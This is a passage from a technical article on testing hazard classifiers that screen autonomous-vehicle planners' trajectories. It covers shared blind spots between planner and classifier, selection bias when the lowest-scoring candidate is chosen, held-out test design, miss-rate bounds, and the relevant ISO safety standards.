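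Much of the scorer's ability therefore carried over to the new trajectories. The three-point gap does not measure exactly how much it lost, because the 100 trajectories may have included fewer good ones. The test was also fairly easy, since the generator and the scorer had trained on the same recordings. A good average score can hide a few very dangerous choices, which matter most for a gate.

### When both models overlook the same pedestrian

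If 100 in every million of the planner's proposals are hazardous and the classifier misses 5% of those, five hazardous actions per million proposals get through. This calculation assumes that the classifier is no more likely to fail when the planner has failed. But a planner often proposes a hazardous action because it has not detected something, and the classifier may not detect it either.

Let $q$ be the share of the planner's hazardous proposals that come from an object neither model detects. The classifier misses all of these and, say, 5% of the rest:

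$$m = q + 0.05\,(1-q)$$

If $q$ is 58%, the miss rate is about 60%, and 60 hazardous actions per million get through instead of five.

A test on distorted recordings would not reveal this. Engineers create the hazards in these recordings by moving a good driver's path, so a hazardous example is no more likely than any other to contain a pedestrian whom the planner fails to detect. The classifier could miss 5% of the hazardous examples in the test but 60% of the planner's own hazardous proposals. A conformal guarantee calibrated on the distorted recordings would not hold for the planner's proposals either.

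Sharing part of the network makes such errors more likely. The scorers that Li and colleagues built for DiffusionDrive and MeanFuser consist of nine networks that share no weights, but all nine use the planner's features, a compressed description of the scene that stays fixed while the scorer trains. The scorer can rank a different trajectory highest than the planner does, but if the features contain no information about a pedestrian, none of the nine networks can account for the pedestrian.

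### Choosing the lowest score

A system that scores many candidates and executes the one with the lowest estimated hazard tends to pick candidates whose hazard the classifier has underestimated. Suppose every candidate in a scene has a true hazard probability of 1%, about seven times the limit of 0.14% from the cost formula. Suppose also that the classifier's errors are independent and normally distributed in the log-odds with a standard deviation of 1, so its estimated odds are within a factor of 2.7 of the true odds about two thirds of the time.

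A single candidate then has a 2.5% chance of scoring below the limit and passing the gate. The chance that at least one passes rises to 40% with 20 candidates and 92% with 100, so a gate that usually works for one proposal usually fails when the planner makes 100.

In real scenes, the candidates' errors partly overlap, which weakens this effect. But if the shared error is an overlooked pedestrian, every path towards the pedestrian will look safer than it is.

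The GTRS results may contain an example. Li and colleagues got an EPDMS of 40.8 when they added the 100 generated trajectories to the full list of 16,384, and 42.0 when they added them to a list half as long. The longer list scored higher on recorded scenes (77.4 against 71.8) but lower on the artificial follow-up scenes (52.7 against 57.3), where the images are often blurred or distorted. If the scorer makes larger errors on such images, a longer list will contain more bad trajectories whose scores are too high. Li and colleagues suggest that the shorter list generalises better to these scenes, but they did not test why.

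Engineers need to record what happens with the candidates that the complete system selects, and calibrate the classifier on those. Calibrating on randomly chosen candidates isn't enough, because the system selects the candidate with the lowest score, not a random one.

### A test procedure

The test should set aside entire hazard types, places and planner versions before training begins. A random split is too easy, because the training and test data then contain the same streets and kinds of hazard. In the Uniform split of *ControlledShifts* (2026), a benchmark for traffic prediction models, the model AutoBot had almost the same error on "seen" scenes (3.21) as on "unseen" ones (3.20). Hecker and colleagues tested their failure predictor only in Switzerland, where they had also trained it.

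Some planner studies already hold out some locations for testing. *Learning Direct Control Policies with Flow Matching for Autonomous Driving* (2026), for example, reserves ten scenarios in Parma, Italy, on motorways and in separate parts of the city. Each scenario has ten starting positions, so the 100 test drives cover only ten scenarios.

New scenes may contain only familiar types of hazard. In *CriticalScenes* (2026), extra training on generated hazards reduced the planner UniAD's collision rate at three seconds from 9.64% to 3.63% on 20 test scenarios. The test scenarios came from different recordings, but the same method generated the hazards for training and testing. To test a classifier on a new type of hazard, engineers could remove every motorcycle collision from its training data and then count how many such collisions it catches. They can restore those examples when they train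 the final version. The result still gives some idea of how the classifier would handle a type of hazard that nobody thought to include.

Paired scenes would help show what the classifier responds to. Engineers could take the trajectory a planner proposes for an original *ExceptionDrive* scene and score it twice, once with the original images and once with the edited ones. If the inserted hazard lies on that path, the score should cross the limit only with the edited images. A score over the limit with the original images would probably be a false alarm.

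Before they have any hazard labels, engineers can also quickly check whether recordings from a new city differ from the old ones by training a network to tell them apart. De Candido's network identified the correct data set 97% of the time for German and American recordings, but only about half the time when both sets came from the same source. High accuracy on a new city's recordings would be a warning that the old test results may not apply there. Accuracy near 50% would suggest that ordinary driving is similar, but rare hazards could still differ.

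The number of independent hazards in the test limits what it can prove. If the true miss rate is $m$, the chance of catching all $n$ hazards is $(1-m)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives the upper bound on the miss rate at 95% confidence:

$$m = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

If the classifier catches all of 60 hazards, the upper limit on its miss rate is therefore about 5%. The earlier figure of 600 examples for a 5% limit came from a looser bound. If it catches all of 300, the limit is 1%, and one miss among the 300 raises it to about 1.6%. The invented audit table has only three junction collisions with oncoming vehicles, so even if the classifier catches all three, the exact formula gives a limit of 63%.

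Engineers need to do the calculation separately for each type of hazard, place and planner they want to make a claim about. The calculation also requires independent hazards, counted the same way as in the coverage audit. The same tests need to include enough ordinary driving to measure false alarms.

Engineers should repeat the test after every planner update, even if the classifier hasn't changed. Suppose the old planner makes 100 hazardous proposals per million and the classifier misses five. An update removes 90 of them, but the remaining ten include the five that the classifier misses. The miss rate has risen from 5% to 50%, and just as many hazardous actions get through as before. This could easily happen if engineers improve the planner on hazards that the classifier already recognises.

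Li and colleagues can train a scorer for a new planner in under an hour on one GPU, so retraining need not take much compute. Testing the scorer takes longer as the planner improves, because hazardous proposals become harder to find.

### Separate checks and unusual inputs

Shared errors are a reason to add a check that does not use the planner's features. An extra sensor is not enough if its data go into the same network. TransFuser++ receives laser scans as well as camera images, yet Gerstenecker and colleagues found that it drove into obstacles clearly visible in the scans. A separate rule could make the car brake for any large solid object in its path, whatever the object is. *AutoAgent0* also uses a separate object detector with rule-based checks. In the worked example, a second check that caught 80% of the hazards the classifier missed would reduce undetected hazards from 60 per million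 to 12. It would add false alarms, and would help much less if it tended to miss the same objects as the classifier.

Shafaei and colleagues propose handling unfamiliar roads with their check for inputs that are too unlike the training data. This could catch a sudden snowstorm or a damaged camera. But the German and American recordings were so easy to tell apart that a sensitive check might reject nearly all driving in the new country. That would be a useful warning before a launch, but the car couldn't provide a service if it were always in fail-safe mode.

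The check can also accept a dangerous scene because it looks ordinary. It might accept the wall with a picture of a road, or a normal street where both models overlook a pedestrian. Uncertainty estimates also have limits. Mohseni and colleagues note that networks can give wrong answers with high confidence when the data change, and that one method for estimating a driving network's uncertainty needed 128 passes through the network.

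More training data from the new setting should help, but not necessarily in the most dangerous scenes. NegWAM's gains in an unfamiliar simulator, for example, came only from the easy scenes.

### What safety standards ask for

Mohseni and colleagues described the two main automotive safety standards as they stood in 2020. ISO 26262 covers hazards from malfunctioning electronics, so it does not apply when a system works as designed but misinterprets a scene. ISO/PAS 21448 covers such limitations. Developers following it should reduce unsafe situations, including ones not yet identified, until the remaining risk is acceptable, and support this with testing. Both standards suggest run-time monitors, but Mohseni and colleagues point out that monitors for conventional software follow fixed rules, and that predicting a learned model's failures is a different kind of problem.

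ISO has since replaced ISO/PAS 21448 with a full standard, ISO 21448:2022, and in 2024 published ISO/PAS 8800, which covers AI in road vehicles. ISO/PAS 8800 calls for a safety argument supported by evidence about the data, the testing and the system's behaviour after release. For a hazard classifier, that evidence should include the missed hazards and false alarms for each held-out hazard type and place, and identify the planner version tested.
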